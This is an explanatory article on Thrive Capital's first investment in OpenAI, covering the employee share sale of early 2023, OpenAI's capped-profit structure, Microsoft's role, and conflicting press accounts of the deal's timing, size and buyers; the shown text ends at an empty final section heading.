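# Thrive Capital's first investment in OpenAI and the share sale of early 2023

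## OpenAI's ownership in 2022 and how private shares are sold

In early 2023, venture capital firms including Thrive Capital of New York bought just over $300 million of shares in OpenAI, the San Francisco developer of ChatGPT, at a valuation of $27 billion to $29 billion. Published accounts differ on when Thrive invested, how much it invested, and whether the money went to OpenAI or to people selling their shares. *The rise of Joshua Kushner* (Shontell, 2023) dates the investment to early 2023, while The Next Web's *Thrive Capital’s first investor letter* dates it to 2022.

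### The nonprofit and its capped-profit subsidiary

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. By early 2019 its leaders expected to need billions of dollars for computing power and staff, but a nonprofit has no shares to sell to investors. In March 2019, OpenAI announced a for-profit partnership called OpenAI LP, which the nonprofit would control (OpenAI, 2019). The partnership could take money from investors and give employees a stake, much as a startup does, but it limited what either group could earn. OpenAI called this a "capped-profit" company.

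Each investor agreed with OpenAI in advance on a cap on how much an investment could return, and anything beyond it went to the nonprofit. For the first round of investors, the cap was 100 times the money they put in, so someone who invested $10 million could collect at most $1 billion. OpenAI expected to grant lower multiples in later rounds, so the often-repeated figure of 100 is a poor guide to what an investor arriving in 2022 or 2023 could earn. A forum post, *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, cites 2023 reports in The Information and The Economist that the caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025, which would double them in about four years. According to the post, OpenAI had not acknowledged the change.

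The partnership's first legal duty was to the OpenAI Charter, the organisation's principles for developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most economically useful work at least as well as a person. Every investor and employee signed papers agreeing that this duty came first, even if they lost some or all of their stake as a result. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a financial interest in the partnership at a time, and only directors without such an interest could vote on decisions where the mission and the investors' interests might conflict, including decisions about payouts. OpenAI also said it was willing to merge with another organisation that shared its values, to avoid a race in which safety suffered, though investors might then receive nothing.

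Venture investors normally expect a company's board to owe its duties to the shareholders, and they often get a seat on it. OpenAI's board, by contrast, could legitimately make decisions that went against its investors' interests.

The press usually refers to OpenAI "shares", but under the 2019 arrangement investors and employees were limited partners whose payouts were capped. That arrangement was still in place in January 2023, when OpenAI (2023) described itself as a capped-profit company that the nonprofit governed. It ended in October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, all holders now own the same ordinary stock in a new company, OpenAI Group PBC, which the nonprofit still controls.

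### Microsoft's position

Microsoft was OpenAI's most important outside partner. It invested $1 billion in July 2019, four months after OpenAI announced OpenAI LP. OpenAI (2019) explained that building a product would have pulled it away from research, so it would instead license some of its technology, with Microsoft as its preferred partner for bringing that technology to market. Microsoft also became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, renting it the computing power it used to train its models. Microsoft (2019) presented the deal as a joint project to build supercomputing technology on Azure, its cloud service.

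A second investment followed in 2021. According to GeekWire's *Microsoft’s new multibillion-dollar OpenAI investment comes with new level of secrecy*, the companies did not announce it at the time, and PitchBook, a database of private deals, had no record of it. An outsider studying OpenAI in 2022 would therefore probably have known about the $1 billion but not the second investment.

The third investment, announced by the companies on 23 January 2023, was much larger. OpenAI called it a "multi-year, multi-billion dollar investment" but gave no exact figure. The usual figure of $10 billion comes from anonymous sources. *It's raining money for ChatGPT company OpenAI* (Bass, 2023) cites one who said the total covered several years. Much of the value was to come as computing on Azure. TechRadar's *Most of Microsoft's $10bn investment in OpenAI has gone on cloud* later relayed a report by the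 news site Semafor that OpenAI had received only a fraction of the sum in cash.

Reports conflict on how Microsoft and OpenAI would divide OpenAI's profits. During the talks, *Microsoft is weighing $10 billion investment in OpenAI, sources say* (Mathews and Kahn, 2023) relayed Semafor's report that Microsoft would take 75% of profits until it had recovered its investment, and would then hold 49% of the company, with other investors holding another 49% and the nonprofit 2%. On those terms, OpenAI would have had to earn about $13.3 billion in profit before Microsoft got $10 billion back, leaving at most a quarter of that profit for everyone else. Two weeks later, one of Bass's sources described a smaller claim, nearly half of OpenAI's financial returns until Microsoft had its money back, up to a set cap. Bass wrote after the deal was announced, so her report is better evidence of the final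 contract, but it relies on one unnamed person. Microsoft treated the investment as immaterial to its business under American disclosure rules and did not publish the financial details.

Under either version, other investors had reason to worry about Microsoft, because any profit it took would not be shared with them. Microsoft could also sell OpenAI's technology to its own customers. Its Azure OpenAI Service, open to a limited set of customers since 2021, offered OpenAI's language and image models, and Mathews and Kahn could not establish how much of that revenue flowed back to OpenAI. Microsoft (2023) said the January 2023 agreement enabled each company to commercialise the resulting technology independently. OpenAI, however, had committed itself to a single cloud provider and could not shop around for computing, which made up much of its costs. Stern (2025), in *The New World*, a friendly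 profile of Thrive, names Microsoft's revenue-sharing agreements and preferential access, along with the nonprofit's control, as reasons for caution about OpenAI in 2022.

Competition regulators later confirmed that Microsoft's interest in OpenAI was more than financial. In January 2025, a staff report by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) examined partnerships between large cloud companies and AI developers, including Microsoft and OpenAI, and found that the cloud companies had gained certain rights of consultation, control and exclusivity. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) spent 16 months investigating whether Microsoft had taken control of OpenAI. During that inquiry, Microsoft acknowledged that it had been able to materially influence OpenAI's policy since 2019, according to Thurrott's *UK CMA Clears Microsoft Partnership with OpenAI*. The CMA called this influence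 strong but did not find that Microsoft controlled OpenAI's commercial policy, according to MLex's *Microsoft-OpenAI relationship detailed in text of UK watchdog's merger analysis* (2025). When investors considered OpenAI in 2022, a nonprofit formally controlled the company, but Microsoft also had considerable informal influence over it.

### Primary investments, secondary sales and tender offers

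Microsoft was putting new resources into OpenAI. By most accounts, the venture firms that bought shares in early 2023 paid existing shareholders rather than the company.

In a primary investment, the company issues new shares and the buyer pays the company. In a secondary sale, an existing shareholder, such as an employee or an early backer, sells shares and receives the money. If a buyer pays $10 million for 1% of a company, the price implies that the whole company is worth $1 billion, which is called its valuation, whichever kind of sale it is. If the shares are new, the company receives the $10 million, and existing shareholders own a slightly smaller percentage than before, which is called dilution. If an employee sold the shares, the employee receives the $10 million, and neither the company's cash nor the other shareholders' percentages change.

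A valuation is therefore an extrapolation from the price of a small part of the company. OpenAI's was less precise than usual, because different investors could hold claims with different caps and Microsoft reportedly had a large claim of its own on the profits.

Shares in a private company do not trade on an exchange, and the company can usually restrict who buys them, so an employee who wants to sell may have no practical way to do so. A tender offer is an organised secondary sale in which one or more buyers offer to purchase shares from many existing holders at a set price, normally with the company's cooperation. Each holder decides whether to accept. Mathews and Kahn, citing The Information, wrote that Sequoia Capital, Tiger Global Management, Bedrock Capital and Andreessen Horowitz had reportedly bought OpenAI shares from existing holders in 2022, at a valuation of about $20 billion.

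The same article distinguished Microsoft's planned investment from the venture firms' effort to buy shares from employees and other insiders, which it described as a tender offer at a valuation of around $29 billion. But Semafor had reported a $29 billion valuation for the Microsoft deal too, as GeekWire noted. The primary investment and the secondary sale were under negotiation in the same month and at the same reported valuation, which may explain some of the later confusion over what Thrive bought.

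Companies have practical reasons to let employees sell their shares. Startups pay people partly in shares, and an employee who has waited years may own valuable shares but lack the cash to buy a house. A publicly traded rival can offer shares that its staff can sell on almost any trading day. Stern describes OpenAI's later tender offers as a weapon in the competition for AI researchers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told him about a recruit who wanted to know whether investors would keep funding the tender offers, because a competing employer had been saying they would not. Altman asked Thrive's founder, Joshua Kushner, to call the recruit. Kushner spent 90 minutes going through the details, starting at two in the morning New York time, and the recruit joined OpenAI.

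Taxes can also force a private company to raise money or list its shares. The payments company Stripe had paid early employees in stock units that let them defer tax until the company went public, but only for a limited number of years. By 2023 the oldest units were close to expiring. According to Stern, unless Stripe raised several billion dollars or listed its shares, its employees faced a tax bill of $2 billion to $3 billion on stock they could not easily sell.

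Shontell points out that the buyer in a tender offer can end up low in the order of payment if the startup collapses. Venture investors who put money into a company directly usually get preferred stock, whose holders are paid first when the company fails or sells cheaply. Employees usually hold common stock, and anyone who buys it from them is generally paid only after the preferred holders. If the company in the example above later sold for $50 million and its preferred holders had a claim to $60 million, the buyer who paid $10 million for the employee's 1% would get nothing.

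### Thrive Capital before OpenAI

Kushner started Thrive around 2010 with a fund of $5 million. In 2011 he raised $40 million from institutions, including $10 million from Princeton University's endowment, and by 2023 the firm was investing its eighth fund, of $3.3 billion. Thrive made only a few large investments a year, in both old and young companies, and its partners worked closely with the founders. Venture firms more commonly spread their money over many young companies, hoping that one or two successes will pay for the failures. Thrive had also used tender offers before it invested in OpenAI.

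The approach produced some quick successes. In 2012, Thrive invested in Instagram days before Facebook bought the company for $1 billion, and roughly doubled its money. But it also backed Juicero, a juice machine maker that came to symbolize startup excess. Large positions can also hurt a fund quickly. Shontell reports that in the autumn of 2023, public filings showed a University of Texas fund had marked down its Thrive investment by 31% after shares of Carvana and Robinhood, two of the biggest holdings in Thrive's newest fund, fell.

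Thrive's closest precedent for OpenAI is its investment in GitHub, a service on which programmers store and share code. Stern gives the fuller account. In 2015 Thrive put 7% of a $400 million fund, about $28 million, into GitHub at a valuation of $2 billion. Soon afterwards GitHub dismissed its finance chief and two other senior executives, and much of Silicon Valley wrote the company off. Thrive sent a newly hired employee, Nabil Mallick, who in effect did the finance chief's job for nine months. Mallick concluded from the company's own figures that its growth was speeding up. Thrive then invested another $120 million in two instalments, at a 25% discount, and its stake went from 1% to 10%. That is roughly consistent with the sums invested, since $28 million at a $2 billion valuation buys 1.4% of a company and $120 million at $1.5 billion buys another 8%.

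Stern does not say who sold Thrive those later shares. Shontell writes that the firm built its stake through tender offers. A discount would be consistent with buying from employees who wanted cash, though a company in trouble might also issue new shares at a discount. Thrive probably bought part of its stake through tender offers, and perhaps most of it.

Microsoft bought GitHub in 2018 for $7.5 billion in stock. A tenth of that is $750 million, about five times the roughly $150 million that Thrive had invested. Stern puts the gain at about seven times, which may include a later rise in Microsoft's shares or may be too high. Thrive kept using tender offers, including to increase its stake in Stripe. In March 2023, while the OpenAI share sale was under way, it put $1.8 billion into Stripe, its largest investment up to then.

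## How Thrive came to invest, March 2022 to January 2023

### From GPT-3 startups to a walk in Arizona

Thrive found OpenAI through startups that used its technology. Vince Hankes, who led the OpenAI investment for Thrive, said in a podcast interview, 20VC's *The OpenAI Memo* (2023), that around late 2021 the firm's partners were meeting startups that sold software for writing marketing copy and blog posts. They kept noticing that the products were a thin layer over another company's model. That model was GPT-3, a text generator that OpenAI had announced in 2020 and offered to developers for a fee. In Fast Company Middle East's *Why Thrive Capital’s Vince Hankes is betting big on OpenAI*, Hankes recalled that OpenAI was "much more of an enigma" to the average investor at the time.

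Kushner had met Altman around 2011, when Altman was advising companies at Y Combinator, a programme that funds and coaches new startups. In March 2022 they saw each other at a private event for technology chief executives in Arizona and went for a walk. According to Shontell, Altman told Kushner all the reasons OpenAI was a risky investment. Microsoft had a complicated partnership with the company and a large stake in it. Nobody knew how the AI market would develop. One company might win nearly all of it, or competitors might copy each advance so quickly that no one made much profit.

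Kushner said he wanted to invest anyway, "in a very meaningful way." He thought OpenAI should be one of Thrive's few large deals. He gave the same month for his approach to Altman in *Josh Kushner* (2026), an interview on the podcast Invest Like the Best.

### Kushner's reasons and the case against

Kushner told Invest Like the Best that Thrive had long been interested in AI but had assumed that only companies with huge existing audiences could build the most capable models. OpenAI had no such audience, but it had a concentration of good researchers and access to computing power. He thought that if those were all that mattered, OpenAI was in the best position to succeed.

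Kushner said a preview of ChatGPT gave Thrive the confidence to invest, because the product might reach a large public without Google's or Microsoft's existing customers. Altman gave him access "a couple of months" after their March conversation. Kushner recalled that he was trying it at his kitchen table at one or two in the morning when his wife came in, and he told her it was going to change the world.

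Some of the objections concerned the nonprofit's control of OpenAI and Microsoft's claims on the company. Stern reports that Kushner told his colleagues that if a company could create enough value, "everything else is solvable." His answer makes some sense, since a company that many people want to fund can often renegotiate awkward arrangements, and OpenAI did eventually replace its capped-profit structure. But in 2022 Thrive had no power to force such a change and would have had to rely on the nonprofit's board and Microsoft to agree to it.

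The price was a separate problem. Shontell puts OpenAI's revenue at an annual rate of about $50 million when Thrive invested at a $29 billion valuation, so buyers were paying 580 times revenue. The price looked less extreme against OpenAI's own forecasts of $200 million in revenue in 2023 and $1 billion in 2024, according to a Reuters report cited in Bloomberg's *ChatGPT Creator OpenAI in Talks for $29 Billion Value, WSJ Says* (2023). The valuation was 145 times the 2023 forecast and 29 times the 2024 forecast, but to meet the 2024 forecast, a company with almost no commercial history would have to multiply its sales twentyfold in about two years.

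When the podcast's host asked how Thrive had arrived at the price, Kushner gave a general argument rather than a calculation. He said other investors hesitated mainly because people in venture capital were not supposed to buy private companies at such valuations. He argued that the largest public technology companies were already worth $3 trillion or $4 trillion and might reach $7 trillion to $10 trillion by the end of the decade, so a private company could plausibly be worth $500 billion or $1 trillion.

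Hankes had made a similar argument to 20VC in 2023. He said investors got stuck trying to measure OpenAI's market and its defences against competitors too precisely, when the technology was too new for good answers. There would be "50 reasons you can say no," he said, but if OpenAI could disrupt internet search, the opportunity was worth about a trillion dollars.

Both arguments are about how much OpenAI could be worth, but a buyer also needs to estimate how likely that outcome is. Suppose OpenAI had a one-in-twenty chance of becoming worth $1 trillion and would otherwise be worth nothing. Its expected value would then be $50 billion, well above the asking price. At one in fifty, it would be $20 billion, below the asking price. Dilution, the years of waiting and any cap on returns would make the purchase less attractive. Neither man said what odds Thrive had in mind. Kushner gave his half-trillion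 example in October 2025, when OpenAI's valuation had already reached $500 billion, so it is less impressive as a forecast.

Kushner may not have had a number. In November 2023, according to Stern, he told the music producer Rick Rubin that he had intuitions he could not explain to anyone, and gave OpenAI as an example. Royle (2024) reports in *Joshua Kushner* that when asked at a conference in November 2024 why he had invested, he named the person running the company and his belief that it would last. He also expected AI to have several winners, including OpenAI. That outcome would fall between the two markets Altman had worried about in Arizona, but by the time of the conference OpenAI had far more customers and the prediction was much easier to make.

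### The round takes shape

In the autumn of 2022 OpenAI was preparing to launch ChatGPT and needed money. Shontell writes that Altman thought developing human-like AI might cost $100 billion over OpenAI's life as a private company. He also expected richer competitors to try to hire his engineers once they saw what ChatGPT could do, which would force him to pay more to keep them. When he began calling venture investors again, he called Kushner first. ChatGPT came out on 30 November.

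Altman was also negotiating with Microsoft, as The Information's *OpenAI, Valued at Nearly $20 Billion, in Advanced Talks with Microsoft For More Funding* revealed in 2022. By the end of that year, prospective investors had received documents that valued OpenAI at $29 billion. Semafor described the documents in January 2023, and Reuters' *Microsoft in talks to invest $10 billion in ChatGPT-owner OpenAI* relayed its report. The documents set a target of the end of 2022 for closing the deal, which might include venture firms as well as Microsoft. OpenAI therefore probably had its price in writing before most of the public excitement about ChatGPT, and the deal was running late by January.

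In early January 2023, The Wall Street Journal reported that Thrive and Founders Fund, a San Francisco venture firm co-founded by Peter Thiel, were in talks to buy OpenAI shares in a tender offer, a story Bloomberg summarised on 5 January. Employees and other existing shareholders would sell at least $300 million of shares at a valuation of about $29 billion. The deal would make OpenAI one of the most valuable American startups on paper, despite its small revenue.

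The Journal described the new price as roughly double the $14 billion valuation in a 2021 tender offer. The Information had given a higher figure, nearly $20 billion, for the sale to Sequoia Capital and three other firms. Mathews and Kahn later dated that sale to 2022, but The Information said in 2022 that it had happened "last year."

OpenAI may have held two sales in 2021 at different prices, or the two newsrooms may have had different information about one sale. Thrive's price looks more daring if the earlier valuation was $14 billion, since $29 billion would then be an increase of 107%, compared with 45% from $20 billion. Either increase would have been steep in 2022, when rising interest rates were pulling down technology valuations, but some investors might have accepted the smaller one even before ChatGPT.

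### When Thrive invested

Stern gives the earliest date for Thrive's commitment, writing that Thrive submitted a term sheet in the spring of 2022. A term sheet sets out the main terms of a proposed investment before anyone signs final contracts. Thrive offered $130 million from its main fund at a valuation of $29 billion. Shontell gives the same valuation and almost the same amount, but dates the investment to early 2023.

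They could both be right, since Thrive could have made its offer in 2022 and paid in 2023. A term sheet usually does not oblige the investor to complete the purchase, and the lawyers still have to draft the final contracts. OpenAI had an unusual corporate structure and was negotiating with Microsoft, so a long delay is believable.

There is good evidence that Thrive paid in 2023. The Journal reported in January that Thrive was still in talks. In December 2022, Reuters put OpenAI's most recent valuation at $20 billion, which would be odd if Thrive had already completed a purchase at $29 billion. Fast Company Middle East also says Thrive did not buy in until 2023. Kushner seems to remember the OpenAI deal as close in time to Thrive's investment in Stripe in March 2023. He told Invest Like the Best that he visited the investor Stan Druckenmiller for advice when Thrive had just made both investments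 and critics were attacking it for them.

The main exception is The Next Web, which says Thrive first backed OpenAI in 2022. Its article draws on Bloomberg's report of a letter from Thrive to its investors, but does not say whether the date comes from the letter. If it does, Thrive may be dating the investment from its offer. Or the article may have paired the final price with the year negotiations began.

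The spring term sheet is harder to confirm, and Hankes's account gives a reason to doubt that it came in spring. He told 20VC that Altman opened the round by demonstrating new technology to many investors over a couple of calls. Hankes identified it as GPT-4, the successor to the models behind the first version of ChatGPT. OpenAI has said that it finished training GPT-4 in August 2022. Altman could have shown an unfinished version earlier, but a demonstration in late summer or autumn seems more likely, and a term sheet for the round would normally come after it. Hankes also spoke within months of the deal, while Stern wrote more than three years after that spring.

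Stern's description of what Thrive saw is also doubtful. He says OpenAI gave the firm a preview of GPT-3 in early 2022, but developers had been using GPT-3 since 2020, and Thrive had already come across it inside other startups' products. Kushner remembers a preview of ChatGPT. Stern may have combined Kushner's story with the one Hankes tells about GPT-3. Kushner's "couple of months" after March would put the preview in about May, just early enough for a term sheet before the end of spring. If he instead tried ChatGPT in the autumn, when OpenAI was preparing to release it, the offer also came later.

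The price is another reason for caution. If Thrive offered $29 billion in the spring, OpenAI was still selling at that price in January, after ChatGPT had become a worldwide success. Sellers rarely leave a price unchanged after such good news. OpenAI might have done so because it had already sent the same terms to other investors, or because it valued Thrive's early support. Thrive may also have discussed a lower price in the spring, and Stern, or someone he interviewed, later remembered the final one.

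Stern interviewed Kushner at length and spoke to 15 of his colleagues, and he describes his access to Thrive as the most extensive the firm had ever granted. But he clearly admires the firm, and his sources had a reason to prefer the earlier date, since an offer made months before ChatGPT makes Thrive look much more farsighted than one made in the autumn. Kushner's podcast interview is a weak independent check on the profile, because Colossus, which published the profile, also produces the podcast and recorded the episode after the profile came out. One of the episode's sponsors was Ramp, a company Thrive had invested in.

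Thrive most likely made its offer in 2022 and completed the purchase in 2023. Without the term sheet or an account from someone at OpenAI, an offer in late summer or autumn is at least as likely as one in spring.

### Whether Thrive made the only offer

Stern also writes that Thrive's term sheet was the only one OpenAI received. At first this seems to conflict with the Journal's report that Founders Fund was in the January talks, and with the fact that several other firms had bought shares by April.

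Hankes gave a more modest version in 2023. When the host of 20VC called the deal one of the most hotly competitive rounds, Hankes disagreed. He said that many investors had seen the same demonstration as Thrive and that "a lot of people" had said no, but he did not say that Thrive was alone. His account supports Stern's picture of a reluctant market, although it also comes from a Thrive partner.

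The number of term sheets is a poor measure of how many firms wanted to invest. In a typical venture round, one firm, the lead investor, negotiates the price and main terms and usually buys a large part of the shares. Others then join on the same terms without writing their own term sheets. Shontell says Thrive led the round. If so, OpenAI could have received a single term sheet and still had half a dozen buyers.

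Timing could also explain it. Firms that declined in 2022 had a strong reason to reconsider after ChatGPT's launch, and by January a price was already circulating, so they no longer needed to propose one. Founders Fund could have joined the talks by saying how many shares it wanted.

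## The share sale of January to April 2023 and its press coverage

### From the January talks to the close

The Wall Street Journal revealed the talks on 5 January 2023. According to The Information, the process had begun the previous autumn, while OpenAI was negotiating with Microsoft. On 10 January, Mathews and Kahn confirmed the valuation of about $29 billion through their own sources, but warned that the terms of both deals could still change. OpenAI and Microsoft announced their deal on 23 January, but the venture firms' purchase took almost three months longer.

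On 17 April, Jon Victor and Erin Woo of The Information, citing one person with direct knowledge, reported that OpenAI had told its employees the tender offer was final. Two people who knew about the negotiations said the price implied a valuation of roughly $27 billion. Victor and Woo could not learn the size of the deal.

The employees sold what Victor and Woo called "profit units", essentially rights to some of OpenAI's future profits. Most press accounts call these units shares. OpenAI had about 400 employees at the time, and the success of products like ChatGPT had made their skills much more sought after. The story's headline described a "talent war".

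The Information's *OpenAI Employees Have Cashed Out $3 Billion in Shares*, published while OpenAI was seeking to raise $40 billion, reported that current and former employees had sold nearly $3 billion in stock since 2021. The sale of early 2023 would account for about a tenth of that.

The size of the sale became public on Friday 28 April, when TechCrunch reported that the deal had closed. Dixit (2023) summarised the story for the Indian magazine Business Today in *ChatGPT maker OpenAI completes $300 million funding at $27 billion-$29 billion valuation*. Venture firms had bought just over $300 million of shares at a valuation of between $27 billion and $29 billion. The amount is consistent with the "at least $300 million" that, according to Bloomberg, the Journal had reported in January. TechCrunch and The Information were almost certainly writing about the same sale, eleven days apart.

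At those valuations, $300 million buys between 1.0% and 1.1% of OpenAI. Divided equally among 400 employees, it would come to $750,000 each. The money from the tender offer went to the sellers, probably in very uneven amounts, since only some employees cashed out and other people may have sold too. In January, Mathews and Kahn had described the sellers as employees and "other insiders", which could include early backers.

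The $2 billion gap in the valuation is harder to explain. In an ordinary funding round, two reporters can give different valuations because one counts the new money and the other does not, but a tender offer brings no new money into the company. The price may have fallen during negotiations, since the $29 billion figure was circulating by January and the $27 billion figure appeared in April. Different buyers may also have paid different prices. In October 2023, The Information's *Thrive Capital to Lead Purchase of OpenAI Employee Shares* still gave the valuation as $27 billion, and described OpenAI as having sold the employee shares to Thrive and other investors "around April". Shontell and Stern, who both interviewed Kushner, use $29 billion. The difference hardly changes what the buyers got, because the higher price is only about 7% above the lower one.

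### How $300 million became $10 billion

Reuters at first badly misreported the TechCrunch story. Babu wrote in *OpenAI closes $10 billion funding round at $27 billion-$29 billion valuation* that OpenAI had closed a new funding round of more than $10.3 billion. Reuters reissued this version to fix the capitalisation of OpenAI's name in the headline but did not correct the $10 billion figure.

The second version was Babu's *OpenAI closes $300 million funding round at $27 billion-$29 billion valuation*. According to its correction notice, the deal was a $300 million share sale, "not $10 billion or $10.3 billion". The Express Tribune, a Pakistani newspaper, had published Reuters' corrected text by 29 April, so the correction came within about a day.

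The notice does not explain the mistake, but someone had apparently added the $300 million share sale to Microsoft's investment, which was widely reported as $10 billion. The resulting total of $10.3 billion was implausible at the stated valuation, since it would have bought more than a third of OpenAI.

ThePrint, an Indian news site that publishes Reuters stories automatically, carried the original and corrected versions of the story on separate pages. The original, with the wrong number, was still online in April 2026.

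OpenAI raised no money from the sale, but even the corrected headline called it a "funding round". Pillai (2023), *OpenAI Closes A Whooping $300 Million Funding Round*, used the same term in its headline, although its text described a share sale. Caproasia's *Creator of ChatGPT Startup OpenAI Raised $300 Million* also said that OpenAI had raised the money, though it kept Microsoft's $10 billion separate. Dixit drew the natural but mistaken conclusion that the money would enable OpenAI to continue its work on AI. A reader who believed this would think that OpenAI had another $300 million to spend on computing and that its existing holders now owned a smaller percentage of the company.

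Some of the confusion arises because people in venture capital often use "round" for any organised purchase by a group of investors. Shontell, for example, calls the October 2023 deal both a "round of financing" and a "tender offer" in one sentence. The word "round" in an account of early 2023 is therefore poor evidence that OpenAI issued new shares.

In late 2023, GZERO Media still confused the two deals, writing that OpenAI had most recently been worth $29 billion "in April after Microsoft invested $10 billion in the company." April was the month of the employee share sale, whereas the $10 billion investment was announced in January. The deals were easy to confuse because both were reported at a $29 billion valuation.

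### The buyers

Dixit's summary of TechCrunch names Tiger Global, Sequoia Capital, Andreessen Horowitz, Thrive and K2 Global as buyers, and adds Founders Fund based on a source who had spoken to TechCrunch. Ten months later, a Reuters story in Cyprus Mail (2024) listed only four firms in its account of the early 2023 sale. The story was about a New York Times report on OpenAI's next tender offer. Several of the buyers already owned part of OpenAI from the earlier sale, which valued the company at about $20 billion.

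| Firm | In Dixit's summary, April 2023 | In Cyprus Mail's list, February 2024 | In the earlier sale, according to Mathews and Kahn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thrive Capital | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sequoia Capital | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| K2 Global | Yes | Yes | No |
| Founders Fund | Yes, from a separate source | No | No |
| Tiger Global | Yes | No | Yes |

Sequoia and Andreessen Horowitz, two of Silicon Valley's largest venture firms, already owned shares and were buying more. They paid 35% to 45% more than in the earlier sale, which suggests that at least some investors who already knew the company thought it was still worth buying. Bedrock Capital, the fourth buyer in the earlier sale, is on neither of the later lists. Mathews and Kahn also named Khosla Ventures and the charitable foundation of Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, as existing investors,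 but neither appears among the 2023 buyers. This was probably Thrive's first purchase of OpenAI shares, as most accounts of its history with the company assume.

There is fairly good evidence that Founders Fund invested. The Journal reported in January that it was in talks, and in April a source told TechCrunch that it had invested. The reports came from different newsrooms, and the second is what one would expect if the talks had succeeded. The fund's absence from the Cyprus Mail list is only weak evidence against this, since a one-sentence summary of an old deal may leave out a buyer.

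Tiger Global, a New York investment firm that made 335 investments in 2021, is the one investor whose participation is in doubt. Caproasia reports the same amount and valuation as TechCrunch but does not list Tiger Global. TechCrunch may have revised its list after Dixit read it, or Caproasia may have shortened it.

Reports on Tiger's return to OpenAI in 2024 offer another test, because reporters usually mention a returning investor's earlier purchases. In October 2024, Business Insider wrote that Tiger had made far fewer investments since the market downturn but had bought $125 million of OpenAI shares. Singh and Hu's *Tiger Global plans to join OpenAI’s multi-billion dollar funding round* dated an earlier investment of $50 million, at a $14.5 billion valuation, to 2019.

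The year 2019 is probably a mistake, because the valuation of $14.5 billion is very close to the $14 billion that SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, the startup behind ChatGPT, discusses tender offer* (2023) gives for the 2021 tender offer. The amounts still disagree, and Tiger may have bought shares more than once. But neither article connects Tiger's earlier purchase with the sale of early 2023. Tiger was already an OpenAI shareholder by then, and someone compiling a list of buyers could have confused it with the firms in the new sale. Or it may have bought a small amount in the new sale that later reporters overlooked. Its participation is therefore unconfirmed.

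### Whether Thrive led the sale

Shontell wrote in December 2023 that Thrive "led a round" in OpenAI early that year, investing nearly $130 million. Fortune (2023), a newsletter promoting her profile, said more loosely that Thrive had "invested" in early 2023 and then "led another round" in October. Fortune (2024) repeated that Thrive had led a funding round in 2023. All three articles come from the same magazine, and the newsletter explicitly relies on Shontell, so the claim probably rests on her reporting alone.

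Dixit's summary of the TechCrunch story lists Thrive fourth among several buyers. The Information's October article calls Thrive the leader of the new deal, but describes the April buyers as "Thrive and other investors". Cyprus Mail similarly says that Thrive led the tender offer completed in February 2024, but that four firms agreed to join the earlier one. Reporters who knew that Thrive led both deals had an obvious place to mention it, but they may not have known. Lead investors are often kept private, and in April 2023 most readers were less interested in Thrive than in Sequoia or Andreessen Horowitz.

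The size of Thrive's purchase supports Shontell. If all of its nearly $130 million went into the tender offer, Thrive bought about 43% of the shares sold. At least three other firms split the remaining $170 million or so, and one of them would have had to take about three-quarters of it to match Thrive. But Today in the Markets' *Thrive Capital*, a repost of a Financial Times profile from 2024, lists the $130 million separately from an undisclosed amount of stock that Thrive had bought from employees. If that distinction applies to the early 2023 deal, some of Thrive's money may have gone to OpenAI for new shares, and its part of the tender offer would have been smaller than 43%.

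Stern's account also suggests that Thrive led the deal, since a firm that submitted the only term sheet would normally be the lead investor. So does Shontell's report that Altman called Kushner first. But Kushner gave Shontell five interviews, and a venture firm has good reason to describe itself as the leader of a deal that turned out well.

Thrive was probably the largest buyer and among the first to commit. Whether it also set the price depends on when it made its offer. If Thrive proposed the $29 billion valuation in the spring, as Stern reports, the other firms joined on Thrive's terms. If it made its offer in the autumn, it may have accepted a price that OpenAI had already put in its investor documents.

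## What Thrive bought and what became of it, 2023 to 2026

### The size of the first stake

Most accounts put Thrive's first investment in OpenAI at about $130 million. Shontell gives "nearly $130 million", and Fortune repeats her figure. Stern mentions a $150 million cheque near the beginning of his article, but his fuller account of the deal gives $130 million "from its main fund". He may have rounded the first figure up, since in the same sentence he rounds Thrive's $1.8 billion investment in Stripe to $2 billion. Or Thrive may have added $20 million from another fund or outside partners.

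At a $29 billion valuation, $130 million buys about 0.45% of OpenAI and $150 million buys 0.52%. At $27 billion, the low end of the reported range, $130 million buys 0.48%. The whole sale covered about 1.0% of the company.

The purchase was modest by Thrive's standards. According to Shontell, the firm had built stakes of nearly 10% in several companies, and it put about 14 times as much money into Stripe that spring. If Stern's "main fund" was Thrive's $3.3 billion eighth fund, the OpenAI investment took up about 4% of it. Thrive's initial investment in GitHub had taken up 7% of an earlier fund. Thrive made its largest OpenAI purchases later.

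### New shares or employees' shares

In January 2023, The Wall Street Journal described only a tender offer. The best support for that account comes from deal documents that Mathews and Kahn analysed for Fortune (2023) a few days later. According to the documents, venture firms were investing through a tender offer of employee shares, in parallel with Microsoft's purchase. The April reports also describe a purchase of existing shares.

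Thrive may also have bought some new shares from OpenAI. Semafor's *Microsoft eyes $10 billion bet on ChatGPT* (2023) reported that other venture firms would join Microsoft's funding, and mentioned the employees' share sale separately. But its sources may have been describing the two parallel deals as one.

The Financial Times profile reposted by Today in the Markets lists the $130 million separately from the stock that Thrive bought from employees. Read literally, this means that the $130 million did not go to employees. But the profile appeared in November 2024, after Thrive had also led a much larger purchase of employee shares, and the reporters may have listed the two separately only because they knew the first amount and not the second. The profile also names OpenAI among the companies in which Thrive built its stake by buying employees' shares.

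Stern writes that Thrive had committed around $700 million to OpenAI by 17 November 2023. The first $130 million and the $400 million that Thrive had pledged to the next tender offer account for $530 million of that, which leaves about $170 million unexplained.

Thrive could have spent the missing $170 million on employee shares in early 2023 only if the first $130 million bought new shares from OpenAI, or if Thrive bought some employee shares outside the tender offer. Otherwise, Thrive would have spent $300 million in the tender offer, which was practically the whole sale, even though at least three other firms were also buying.

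More simply, Thrive may have raised its pledge to the second tender offer after August, or Stern may have included money from outside partners. According to the Financial Times profile, Thrive has invested in OpenAI partly through special purpose vehicles, which pool money from several investors to buy into a single company.

Thrive probably bought all or most of its first stake from existing holders. Fortune's reporters had seen the deal documents, while the case that Thrive bought new shares depends on the wording of later articles and on a total that Stern does not break down.

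### The terms of the stake

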